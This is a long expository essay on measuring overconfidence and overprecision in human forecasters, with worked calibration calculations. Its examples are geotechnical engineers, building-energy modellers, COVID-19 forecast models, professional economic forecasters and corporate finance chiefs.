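The confidence ratio often depends more on the task than on the person. Researchers gave 381 American baseball fans three ten-question tests, in which they predicted the winners of baseball games, solved visual puzzles and guessed strangers' weights from photographs. On average they got 5.0 predictions right and thought they had got 5.5, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio for the puzzles was also close to 1, at 0.96. But they guessed only 1.9 of the weights to within ten pounds and thought they had managed 5.4, a ratio of 2.9.

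People who were more overconfident than others on one test tended only weakly to be so on another. The correlation in overestimation between tests averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When 138 of the fans took similar tests ten months later, their earlier results only modestly predicted their new ones.

Overprecision seemed much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.68, because people were asked the same kind of question each time. In another study, 242 people estimated how many blurred images they had identified correctly, then expressed their certainty as a rating, a bet, a 90% interval and a set of probabilities. The correlations between the four methods averaged only 0.11, so someone who reports high certainty on a rating scale may still give a wide interval.

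Lawson and colleagues found a stable common core, but they accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Both results can be right, because averaging more tests cancels out more of the noise. If any two tests correlate at 0.12, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives an average of three tests a reliability of only 0.29. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for research, would take about 17 tests. So psychologists may be able to detect a trait that a manager with one or two audited spreadsheets could not see.

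Differences in skill make overconfidence harder to measure, because people who do badly have more room to overestimate themselves. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual Differences in Overconfidence: A New Measurement Approach*, designed a test to avoid this problem, using images so blurred that people can hardly do better than guess. Differences in people's estimates of their own performance therefore reflect mainly confidence. Rahnev (2025) likewise holds that measures of how well people judge their own accuracy should not depend on how well they do the task. The confidence ratio cannot meet this standard because its denominator is performance.

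But removing skill from the test makes the average ratio harder to interpret. The baseball fans also took the blurred-image test in their second round. On average, they got 5.6 out of ten right and thought they had got 2.4, a ratio of 0.42. With two options for each image, guessing should give about five right answers, so many of them probably counted only the images they had recognised. The test may be able to rank people by confidence, but its average ratio cannot show whether they are overconfident at work.

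Even a reliable ratio, published alone, would not show whether someone was overconfident because their confidence was high or because their accuracy was low. A modeller who believes 90% of her formulas are right when 60% are has a ratio of 1.5, and so does one who believes 75% are right when 50% are. The first has fair skill but too much confidence, while the second may mainly need to learn to build better spreadsheets. Lawson and colleagues found that traits such as narcissism were generally linked to overconfidence through either confidence or accuracy, and seldom through both.

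No known study has tested whether a person's confidence ratio stays the same from one model to the next. Thorne and colleagues could have started to test this with their 2004 data, since each student did several tasks, but they published only averages for the whole group.

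## Engineers and epidemiologists whose models were tested against outcomes

Engineers and epidemiologists can eventually compare some of their predictions with measured results, such as the height at which an embankment fails, the energy a building uses or the number of people who die of a disease in a given week. Most working spreadsheets are never tested this way. If the modeller has also given intervals, the confidence ratio is the stated hit rate divided by the achieved hit rate. This version of the ratio measures overprecision and needs no marking key. For example, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5.

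### An embankment loaded until it failed

Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in how soil and rock behave under load, to predict the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

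The embankment was probably one outside Boston. In the summer of 1974, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the state's public works department set out to load one stretch of it until it collapsed and see which methods had best predicted its behaviour. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, the embankment was 40 feet high and had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968.

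The stated hit rate was 50% and the actual rate was zero, so the ratio is undefined, as it was for the tasks Thorne's students left unattempted. The difference score is 50 percentage points. If each range had independently had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

But the ranges were not independent, because all seven engineers were predicting the same collapse. If the clay was stronger or weaker than the soil tests implied, well-calibrated engineers who relied on those tests could all have missed. Lichtenstein and colleagues described this problem with a deceptive question, and here there was only one question. The ranges were clearly too narrow on this occasion, but to learn how often such engineers are right, researchers would need many embankments, and few are built to be tested to failure.

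Experiments with many questions are a better guide to the usual size of the mistake. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post that reproduces Hynes and Vanmarcke's graph, quotes a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa. Twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside them, so the hit rate was about 33% and the confidence ratio was 1.5. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the results varied so much between questions and between people.

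*Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* concludes that geotechnical experts generally estimate average trends well but underestimate uncertainty. One likely reason is that the spread of an engineer's test results doesn't reveal systematic errors, such as a test method that always reads too high. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a review of how engineers analyse risk in soil and foundations, distinguishes these errors from the scatter among soil tests. Scatter tends to average out over a large volume of soil, but systematic errors do not.

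Suppose an engineer has 36 independent tests of a clay's strength, with a standard deviation of 30%. The random error in their average is 5% (30/√36). If she considers only this error, her 50% range will extend about 3.4% either side of the average. If the test method also has a systematic error of 15%, the total error is about 15.8% and the range should extend 10.7% either side. Even with correct arithmetic, her narrower range would contain the true strength only about 17% of the time, giving a confidence ratio of about 3.

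Engineers can also overestimate uncertainty. Some of the scatter in test results comes from the tests rather than the soil. According to the lecture, structures would fail far more often than they do if all the scatter reflected real variation in the soil.

### Later prediction contests

In 1989 the Malaysian Highway Authority built a trial embankment on soft marine clay in the valley of the Muar River. It investigated the soil in detail and invited about thirty consultants to predict how the embankment would perform, including the height at which it would fail. The embankment failed when the fill was 5.4 metres thick.

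Morgenstern, a geotechnical engineer at the University of Alberta, used this contest in a lecture on uncertainty, along with the MIT contest and others on the loads that footings and driven piles could bear. He rated a prediction excellent if it was within 5% of the result, good if within 15%, fair if within 25%, poor if within 50%, and bad beyond that. At Muar, an excellent prediction therefore had to lie between about 5.1 and 5.7 metres, while anything from 2.7 to 8.1 metres was rated poor or better.

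These classes measure accuracy but not confidence, and the more accurate forecaster can be the more overconfident one. A consultant who predicted 6.5 metres, give or take 0.2, would have been rated fair by Morgenstern's standard but would have been badly overprecise. One who predicted 7 metres, give or take 3, would have been rated poor, even though her range contained the answer. The contests could have measured both accuracy and confidence by requiring every entrant to give a range.

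Morgenstern also used the engineer T. William Lambe's classification of predictions. Type A predictions come before the event, type B during it and type C afterwards, when the predictor may already know the result. Only type A is a fair test of confidence, because someone who knows the result can adjust a model until it agrees. Most of the MIT predictions of how the ground would deform came before the loading began. *Numerical prediction of the IJkDijk trial embankment failure* (Melnikova, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) describes a more recent Dutch programme whose organisers rightly announced a prediction competition before they made three full-scale dykes fail.

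### Building-energy modellers

New buildings often use more energy than their designers predicted, a difference called the performance gap. In *The building performance gap*, Imam, Coley and Walker (2017) examined whether the people who simulate buildings contribute to it. They asked 108 professional modellers how much each of 21 inputs, such as insulation values and occupancy schedules, mattered to the annual energy use of a real building. The researchers used measurements from the building to set up a simulation. They changed one input at a time, ranked the inputs by their effect on energy use and compared this ranking with the modellers' answers.

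There was little correlation between the two. The modellers did not agree with one another either, and many rated inputs as important that others thought irrelevant. Neither higher qualifications nor many years of modelling experience made a difference to accuracy. Experience does not seem to have helped at all here, whereas Panko expected it to help with spreadsheet errors for about the first six months.

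The most quoted finding is that a quarter of the modellers appeared to do worse than someone answering at random. It sounds worse than it is. If all 108 had answered at random, about half would have done worse than the average random answer, so a quarter suggests that the group knew something, though not much. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers found this quarter by sorting the modellers into clusters.)

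Imam and colleagues did not ask the modellers how sure they were, so we cannot calculate a confidence ratio. Their disagreement shows that many of the modellers must have been wrong, but not that they were overconfident. The same is true of the financial analysts whose valuations differed widely.

The answer key also has limits, since it came from a simulation, although one based on measurements. The researchers changed one input at a time, which misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. The ranking also depends on how far they moved each input, because a large change to a minor input can affect energy use more than a small change to a major one.

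Coley suggests that modellers get too little feedback. They rarely compare their results with how the finished building performs, so their judgement may drift over the years without anyone noticing. This would explain both the disagreement and why experience did not help, but the study did not test it. A direct test would compare modellers who regularly see energy bills from their buildings with modellers who never do. In the University of Bath's *Tighter building controls and better education needed*, Walker called instead for better education in building physics, pointing out that there was no in-depth qualification in building modelling. Education may well help, but the study gives little support for this remedy, because better-educated modellers did no better, unless their education had covered the wrong things.

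Newspaper coverage went further than the evidence. CIBSE Journal's *Energy modellers reject blame for performance gap* (2017) reports that The Telegraph accused modellers of misleading building owners about their energy bills and compared the matter to the diesel emissions scandal. Imam and colleagues had tested whether modellers knew which inputs mattered, not whether their predictions were too low or whether they were dishonest. A modeller who misjudges the inputs could overestimate energy use as easily as underestimate it. Diamond and das Bhaumik, in *Model answer*, objected that blaming one discipline ignores everyone else involved in designing and constructing a building, but they agreed that modellers, like other designers, need to learn how their buildings perform in use.

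### COVID-19 models and their intervals

Epidemic forecasters have supplied far more data than engineers have. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) checked how well 27 individual models and the Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, predicted weekly deaths. The table covers forecasts for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks to October 2021.

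| Model | Hit rate of 95% intervals | Ratio | Hit rate of 50% intervals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA-SuEIR (lowest hit rates) | 31% | 3.1 | 9% | 5.6 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 1.6 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Median of the 27 individual models | 78% | 1.2 | 41% | 1.2 |
| Baseline (same deaths as last week) | 88% | 1.1 | 51% | 1.0 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 1.0 | 70% | 0.7 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 1.0 | 56% | 0.9 |
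| Ensemble | 90% | 1.1 | 53% | 0.9 |

None of the 28 models achieved 95% coverage with its 95% intervals. Most look only mildly overconfident by the confidence ratio, but much more so by the error ratio, which compares actual with expected misses. The median model's intervals missed 22% of the time instead of 5%, more than four times the expected rate. Even the ensemble's intervals missed at twice the expected rate.

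A 95% interval is a poor way to detect underconfidence because the ratio cannot fall below 0.95, even if the interval always contains the outcome. For a 50% interval, the ratio can fall to 0.5. DeepGLEAM was clearly underconfident by its 50% intervals, which were much too wide, but a little overconfident by its 95% intervals, which were slightly too narrow. This means it overestimated ordinary variation and slightly underestimated the extremes.

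A model could also be overconfident and still useful. USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes, but its overall score, which improves when intervals are narrow and contain the outcome, was 25% better than the baseline's. Another model's intervals, those of epiforecasts-ensemble1, contained a respectable 87% of outcomes, but its central estimates were off by nearly three times as much as the baseline's. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) likewise found that good predictions and good estimates of uncertainty did not necessarily go together. Many of the 22 individual models they examined gave narrow but inaccurate intervals in their four-week-ahead forecasts for 2021.

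Colonna and colleagues also report that most models did worse than the baseline, while Cramer and colleagues report that most did better. The two studies covered different periods and scored the models differently. Colonna and colleagues used a method designed for judging human experts, which gives narrow intervals almost no credit unless they are also well calibrated. A model with narrow but overconfident intervals can therefore score badly by this method and well by the one Cramer and colleagues used.

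The ensemble had better overall accuracy than any individual model, and its 95% intervals had a higher hit rate than those of all but two models. For most of the period, the ensemble used the median of the teams' values at each probability level. Intervals combined this way are about as wide as a typical team's, so the improvement probably came mostly from better placement. Like Panko's groups of three, the ensemble narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by being more accurate.

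The teams allowed for the greater difficulty of predicting further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, but the hit rate barely changed for most models, so their intervals must have widened roughly in proportion to the error. The teams handled turning points less well. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

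These misses were clustered, so the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Each model made roughly 10,000 to 15,000 forecasts, but a single unexpected wave could cause dozens of misses across neighbouring states and successive weeks. Some misses were not the modellers' fault, because a state might report a backlog of old deaths in a single week.

### The experts' own intervals

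Experts in fields such as epidemiology and statistics also gave narrow intervals when they relied on their own judgement. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts, recruited through social media, four questions about the pandemic. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. For each question, the experts gave an estimate and then a range they thought had about a 75% chance of containing the answer.

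| Question, for the end of 2020 | Experts' median estimate | Outcome | Experts' hit rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 2.1 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 1.9 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 1.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 1.3 |

Experts who answered everything captured an average of 1.82 of the four outcomes in their ranges, a hit rate of 46% and a ratio of 1.6. Members of the public did much worse. Even those in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged 0.68 of four, a ratio of 4.4.

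The experts did better partly because they knew more. Some probably knew the early estimates of how deadly the virus was, which would have helped with the last two questions. They also seem to have allowed for more uncertainty. On British deaths, their median estimate was hardly better than the numerate public's (30,000 against 25,000), but their ranges contained the outcome more than twice as often.

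Only the number of deaths was a direct count. Recchia and colleagues took the British fatality rate from a model by Imperial College London and divided deaths by it to estimate the number of infections. If that rate was wrong, so were the answers used to score two of the four questions. But such an error can't fully explain the overconfidence, since the experts' hit rate was lowest on deaths.

The survey's format may have made the experts look more overconfident than they were. They gave a single estimate before giving a range, which tends to keep the range close to that estimate, and most presumably answered on the spot without running a model. Scientists who advise governments might take more care. The survey also asked only four related questions about one epidemic, so it has the same limitation as a test on one embankment.

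American experts' accuracy depended on what they had to predict. Eighteen specialists in infectious disease modelling, surveyed on 16 and 17 March 2020, forecast how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The specialists' combined 80% interval ran from 10,500 to 81,500, according to Recchia and colleagues. The actual number was 139,061, above the highest value that 15 of the 18 had considered.

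In the same research project, experts also forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. According to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, their combined 90% interval contained the eventual figure of about 337,000 in all five surveys between March and May. These intervals were very wide, with upper limits between 517,000 and 1.7 million. They also combined many people's forecasts, so they reflected disagreement among experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty, and an individual expert's interval could have been much narrower. Because all five surveys were about the same total, the result is closer to one success than to five.

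The experts in these surveys mostly predicted too few cases and deaths, whereas experts in the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to predict too many. Recchia and colleagues argue that the experts' ranges were too narrow in both cases. They also cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of roughly 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, in which experienced professionals mostly answered real questions in their own fields. In every study, the 90% ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time on average. But the size of the shortfall varied greatly, and on some questions the experts were underconfident.

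### Whether a narrow interval shows an overconfident builder

An engineer who gives a range for an embankment is stating her own belief, but a COVID-19 model's interval is calculated, and the modellers may not believe it.

*COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States* reports that its model's 95% intervals for the following week contained the outcome 88.2% of the time, and describes the intervals as reasonable, "albeit with over-confidence". The model's confidence ratio is therefore 1.08 (95/88.2). But modellers who know this figure would presumably expect the next interval to contain the outcome about 88% of the time, so their own ratio would be about 1.

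The Hub's baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's and took its intervals from past changes. This required no opinion about the epidemic, yet its 95% intervals contained only 88% of outcomes. Intervals can therefore be too narrow merely because the future differs from the past. But 24 of the other 26 individual models had lower hit rates than the baseline, so the epidemic's unpredictability can't fully explain their misses.

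Many of the intervals left out changes in policy and behaviour. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for everything that might happen, but Cramer and colleagues found that most models relied on assumptions about what governments, the public and the virus would do. Suppose a modeller's 95% intervals are perfectly calibrated as long as policy stays the same, which happens 80% of the time, and contain the outcome only 10% of the time when it changes. Her overall hit rate will be

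0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

That is the median hit rate in the table. She may know that policy could change, and if so she is not overconfident. But anyone who reads her interval as the Hub intended will be overconfident.

The hardest case to judge is a forecast that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington made in mid-April 2020. It implied that the American outbreak would be over by 4 August with just over 60,000 deaths, but more than 150,000 people had died by then. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* treats the low estimate as unrealistic optimism and the narrow intervals as overconfidence, both psychological biases.

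The narrow intervals could also have come from the method, without anyone at IHME being sure of the forecast. At that time IHME was fitting the record of deaths with a smooth curve that rose and then fell. Intervals from such a model mostly reflect uncertainty about the curve's height and timing, not about whether deaths will follow that kind of curve.

IHME's modellers chose the method and published the intervals, and they could have widened them once the misses became obvious. IHME did change its model, but the later version's 95% intervals still contained only 59% of outcomes over the whole period that Cramer and colleagues studied. Intervals that stay too narrow for so long are harder to blame on a single faulty assumption, which makes overconfidence a more plausible explanation. Other explanations remain possible, since a team may care more about its central estimate or may think that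 very wide intervals would be useless to the officials who read them.

Researchers could test whether the builders themselves are overconfident by asking each one, before the results are known, how often the model's intervals will contain the outcome. None of these evaluations did so. If a model's 95% intervals contain the outcome 78% of the time, the model's confidence ratio is 1.2 (95/78). A builder who expected 95% has the same ratio and is overconfident. A builder who expected 75% has a ratio of 0.96 and has judged her model well, but she should not have labelled the intervals 95%.

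## Economic and financial forecasters

The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters state their own probabilities, whereas a COVID-19 model's intervals may not reflect what its builders believe. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs this quarterly survey, whose records go back to 1968. The respondents forecast the American economy as part of their jobs, many at banks and large companies. Most probably use models, but a forecaster who distrusts her model can give a wider spread of probabilities than the model produces.

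### Confidence read from a spread of probabilities

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters spread 100% across ranges of possible growth or inflation. One might put 10% on growth of 0 to 1%, 55% on 1 to 2%, 30% on 2 to 3% and 5% on 3 to 4%. Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the probability economists gave their most likely range with how often that range proved right. The economist in this example has a confidence of 55% and is right only if growth falls between 1 and 2%. Growth of 2.1% counts as a miss, although she gave the next range a 30% chance. This is fair over many forecasts, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 55% already allows for narrow misses.

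Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 forecasts. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to an abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). This gives a confidence ratio of 2.3 and a difference score of 30 percentage points. The error ratio is lower, at 1.6, because the forecasters expected to be wrong 47% of the time and were wrong 77% of the time.

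The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that when forecasters put 100% on a single range, they were right only two-thirds of the time. These forecasts look less overconfident than the average forecast on the confidence ratio (1.5 against 2.3), but slightly more so on the difference score (33 points against 30). Their certainty was still informative, since they were right almost three times as often as the average forecast. Many may date from late in the year, when most of the data on that year's growth are already out. If so, some of the misses were probably close. For example, an economist who is certain of 1.9% growth and puts 100% on the range from 1 to 2% is wrong if growth is 2.1%.

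Campbell and Moore found little evidence of optimism, so the forecasters' main fault was overprecision. They split the data in two, looked for patterns in one half, and gave priority to those that also appeared in the other. This guards against chance patterns, but not against the effect of a few big surprises. Unless the halves covered different years, a recession that forecasters failed to predict would have affected the results in both.

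For a rough calculation, suppose that each range is one percentage point wide and centred on the forecaster's estimate, and that her errors follow a normal distribution. If she is 53% sure of the range, she expects her errors to have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If she is right 23% of the time, their actual standard deviation is about 1.7 points. Her stated uncertainty is only about 40% of what it should be, as low as for the narrowest intervals that Soll and Klayman studied.

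### Near and distant forecasts

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a milder conclusion from the same survey. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, covers forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. For each forecast, it divides the squared error by the variance implied by the forecaster's probabilities. This ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average was between two and four, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected (the square roots of two and four). For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, so the forecasters were, if anything, underconfident.

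These estimates are imprecise because, although the survey has run for decades, each year produces only one figure for growth and one for inflation. The evidence of overconfidence is statistically clear only for growth forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation forecasts, it isn't clear however far ahead they are made.

Part of the disagreement with Campbell and Moore may come from the measures. The probability on the likeliest range shows how sharply a forecast peaks, while the variance depends heavily on the small probabilities far from the peak. For example, a forecaster might put 60% on one range and 5% on each of the four ranges above it and the four below. If the ranges are one point wide, her stated standard deviation is about 1.8 points. If her errors have that standard deviation and follow a normal distribution, she will pass the New York test, but her likeliest range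 will be right only about 22% of the time, which gives a confidence ratio of 2.7.

Few real forecasts look like that, but the example shows that the same data can give different estimates of how overconfident forecasters are. The two studies also cover different years, and Campbell and Moore's data include the turbulent 1970s. Researchers must also choose which growth figure to count as the outcome, because statistical agencies keep revising these figures for years.

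The mathematician Orrell gives a third figure for the survey in *The future looks (too) bright* (2013), where he writes that true growth fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals more than a quarter of the time. If the miss rate were exactly a quarter, the confidence ratio would be 1.2. Assuming normal errors, it would also mean that errors were about 1.4 times as large as expected, which is at the low end of the New York estimate.

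It is also unclear whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty can help a reader decide which forecasts to trust. For next year's growth, the most confident forecasters usually state a standard deviation below one percentage point, while the least confident often state more than two. In *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, the research behind the blog post, Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro found that for growth almost two years ahead, the more confident economists were no more accurate than the rest, and forecasts made in periods of high stated confidence were no more accurate than those made at other times. As the forecast year drew closer, stated uncertainty and accuracy came to match one for one.

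Averaging many forecasts reduces the harm from individual overprecision, provided the errors fall on both sides of the truth. Weitz (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, compared the survey with probabilities for economic growth from American finance chiefs. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another three times as much as the professionals did, but their consensus was just as accurate, so many of their individual forecasts must have been far from the truth. Someone who hears only one finance chief's forecast and trusts his stated confidence does not benefit from averaging.

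### Why knowing more does not close the gap

Campbell and Moore found that experienced forecasters were more often right than newcomers. But the experienced forecasters were also more confident, which offset their greater accuracy.

Even if the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same in percentage points, veteran forecasters would have a lower confidence ratio because they were right more often. The lower ratio would not prove that they had learned anything, since weaker forecasters may leave the survey early.

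An experiment with intervals shows more clearly how knowledge and confidence can rise together. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals, many of them at firms such as Hewlett-Packard, to give 90% intervals for 40 quantities. Half the quantities were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one set and novice on the other. A difference between experts and novices therefore could not simply reflect the professionals' greater age or work experience.

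On questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of UCSD students who were postgraduates, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence ratios are 2.0 for experts and 2.2 for novices. The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth. This alone would have raised their hit rate, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowered it.

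Suppose a novice and an expert each estimate ten percentages and give 90% intervals. The expert's central estimates are half as far off, but she also makes her intervals half as wide, so they contain the true value about as often as the novice's.

| | Errors of the ten central estimates, in points | Interval | Intervals that contain the truth | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 9 points either side | 4 | 2.25 |
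| Expert | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4.5 points either side | 4 | 2.25 |
| Expert using the novice's width | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9 points either side | 9 | 1.0 |

The expert could have been perfectly calibrated by giving intervals as wide as the novice's. Instead, she used all her extra knowledge to be more precise.

That isn't necessarily bad for the people she advises. McKenzie and colleagues point out that if a house sells for $525,000, most buyers would rather have had an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, than one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it. A client who knows that experts are overprecise can also correct for it. If the client doubles the expert's intervals in the table, nine out of ten will contain the true value, with a margin of 9 points. The novice would need a margin of 18 points to do as well.

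On questions that asked for a quantity, however, experts' hit rate was 43% and novices' was 36%, a statistically significant difference. The experts' intervals were again better centred, but they were no narrower overall. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the size of the numbers, because the true answers averaged 27 billion for the IT industry and 12,000 for the university. They expect equal hit rates to be the normal result, which is reasonable but means treating half of their own data as the exception.

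The participants answered questions on subjects they knew about, but not the kind of question they dealt with at work. A 2003 study of exchange rates by Önkal and colleagues, described by McKenzie and colleagues, comes closer to a forecaster's job. Currency experts predicted the direction of change and the rate itself better than well-informed novices did. Yet both groups' 90% intervals for the next day and the next week contained the actual rate only 40 to 56% of the time, and the hit rates of the two groups did not differ. The experts' intervals were no narrower than the novices', so the trade-off in the table can't explain why the hit rates were the same. Perhaps the experts' central forecasts were not better by enough to affect the hit rate.

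People with more training can even be more overconfident. In a 1991 study by Yates, McDaniel and Brown, finance students assigned probabilities to six ranges of change in a stock's price, much as the professional forecasters do for growth. The graduate students were more overconfident than the undergraduates.

### What people expect of experts

People who consult an expert seem to expect an interval that is both narrower than a novice's and more often right. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict how novices and experts had done. The students expected novices' intervals to be right 48% of the time, close to the actual 41%, but they expected experts' intervals to be right 75% of the time, when the actual figure was 44%.

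The students also wrongly expected their own group to do better on questions about their university. They predicted that their fellow students' intervals would contain the correct answer 73% of the time and the IT professionals' 47%, but the professionals had the higher hit rate on those questions too. This error is closer to overplacement than to overprecision, although the students were ranking their group rather than themselves.

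Such expectations can be expensive. McKenzie and colleagues cite a case from Russo and Schoemaker in which a large American manufacturer asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales and planned a factory's capacity around it. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Chief financial officers have supplied the largest set of intervals from people in business. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance executives what the S&P 500 share index would return over the next year. Each executive gave an expected return, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) reports the 13,346 forecasts the researchers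 collected.

In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues added surveys up to 2017. The hit rates come from both papers.

| Period | Hit rate of 80% intervals | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 to March 2011 | 36.3% | 2.2 |
| Least volatile quarters of that period | 59% | 1.4 |
| Third quarter of 2011 onwards | 24.0% | 3.3 |
| All surveys | 31.5% | 2.5 |

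In the longer data, the finance chiefs' average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so on average they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. But they expected returns to have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, when the true figure was 17.1. If returns followed a normal distribution, 80% intervals that narrow would contain about 32% of them, even if the forecasts were perfectly centred. This is almost exactly the hit rate over all the surveys, so the narrowness of the intervals is enough to explain that rate.

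The finance chiefs could have done much better by looking at past returns. In the earlier surveys, their average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. An interval covering the middle 80% of past one-year returns would have been 42.2 points wide, and only 3.4% of them gave one wider than that. This comparison is a little harsh, since someone in a calm market could reasonably give a narrower interval than the long-run record suggests, but even in the calmest quarters the hit rate was 21 points too low.

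As with the COVID-19 forecasts, the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The first 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten separate years, one of which included the financial crisis. None of the 280 executives surveyed for the first quarter of 2008 gave an interval that contained the next year's return. Good years can also cause misses, since an interval 14 points wide centred on 5% ends at 12%, and the index rose by about 30% in 2013. The exact hit rate in any one period depends on a few such years, but the narrowness of the intervals does not, because executives give them before anyone knows the result.

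Only 5 to 8% of the executives who received the survey usually replied, and those who did may have been unusually sure of their views. Predicting share prices isn't a finance chief's main job either. Their forecasts for their own firms are more relevant to modellers, and Ben-David and colleagues found the same fault there. When finance chiefs gave a range for the return on their firms' own projects, it implied far less variation than the firms' past returns on investment did. Those who gave narrow intervals for the stock market also tended to give narrow ones for their projects. (Lawson and colleagues would expect this, since they found that overconfidence has a stable core.)

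### Learning from a missed interval

Many of the finance chiefs answered repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could see what they did after a miss. On average, the finance chiefs widened their next interval by only about 2 points, from a starting width of 12.3. At that rate, they would need 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that returns since 1950 suggest. In practice they would never reach that width, because the adjustment shrank from 3 points after a first miss to zero after a ninth.

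The forecasters with the worst calibration in their first four forecasts also learned least from their misses. The worst-calibrated quarter of forecasters widened their intervals by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best-calibrated quarter.

Boutros and colleagues argue that this is how a rational person who started out overconfident would behave. Someone who firmly believes that returns vary little will treat a crash as a freak event and barely change her mind. Each new year of data also has less influence on a belief that already rests on many years. The argument explains why overprecision lasts, but not where it comes from, because the model takes the initial false certainty as given. It also doesn't explain why a rational finance chief would need to miss nine times to learn how much returns vary, when she could look up the last sixty years of returns.

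Success may make forecasters more overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder in which German stock-market forecasters became more overconfident after successful forecasts. A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow will still be right sometimes, and could take each success as proof of skill.

### Too much faith in one's own information

Forecasters can reveal overconfidence by how they change their forecasts, even if they never state a probability. An economist who forecasts growth has public data and her own private analysis. Suppose the public data point to 2% and her analysis to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, she should forecast 3%. If she wrongly thinks her own analysis is twice as reliable, she gives it two-thirds of the weight and forecasts 3.3%. Over many such cases, she will revise her forecasts too far, and when she raises a forecast,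 growth will tend to fall short of it.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters revise too far. They also found that forecasters react too strongly to some public information and too weakly to other kinds, which existing theories could not explain. A model in which forecasters are overconfident in their own information fits both findings.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reached a similar conclusion using the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their explanation also accounts for why the outcome tends to fall below an individual's new forecast when she raises it, but above the average forecast when the average rises. Each forecaster overreacts to her own information, but no one has all the information the others have, so the average forecast moves too little. They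 found strong overconfidence in private information in every model they estimated.

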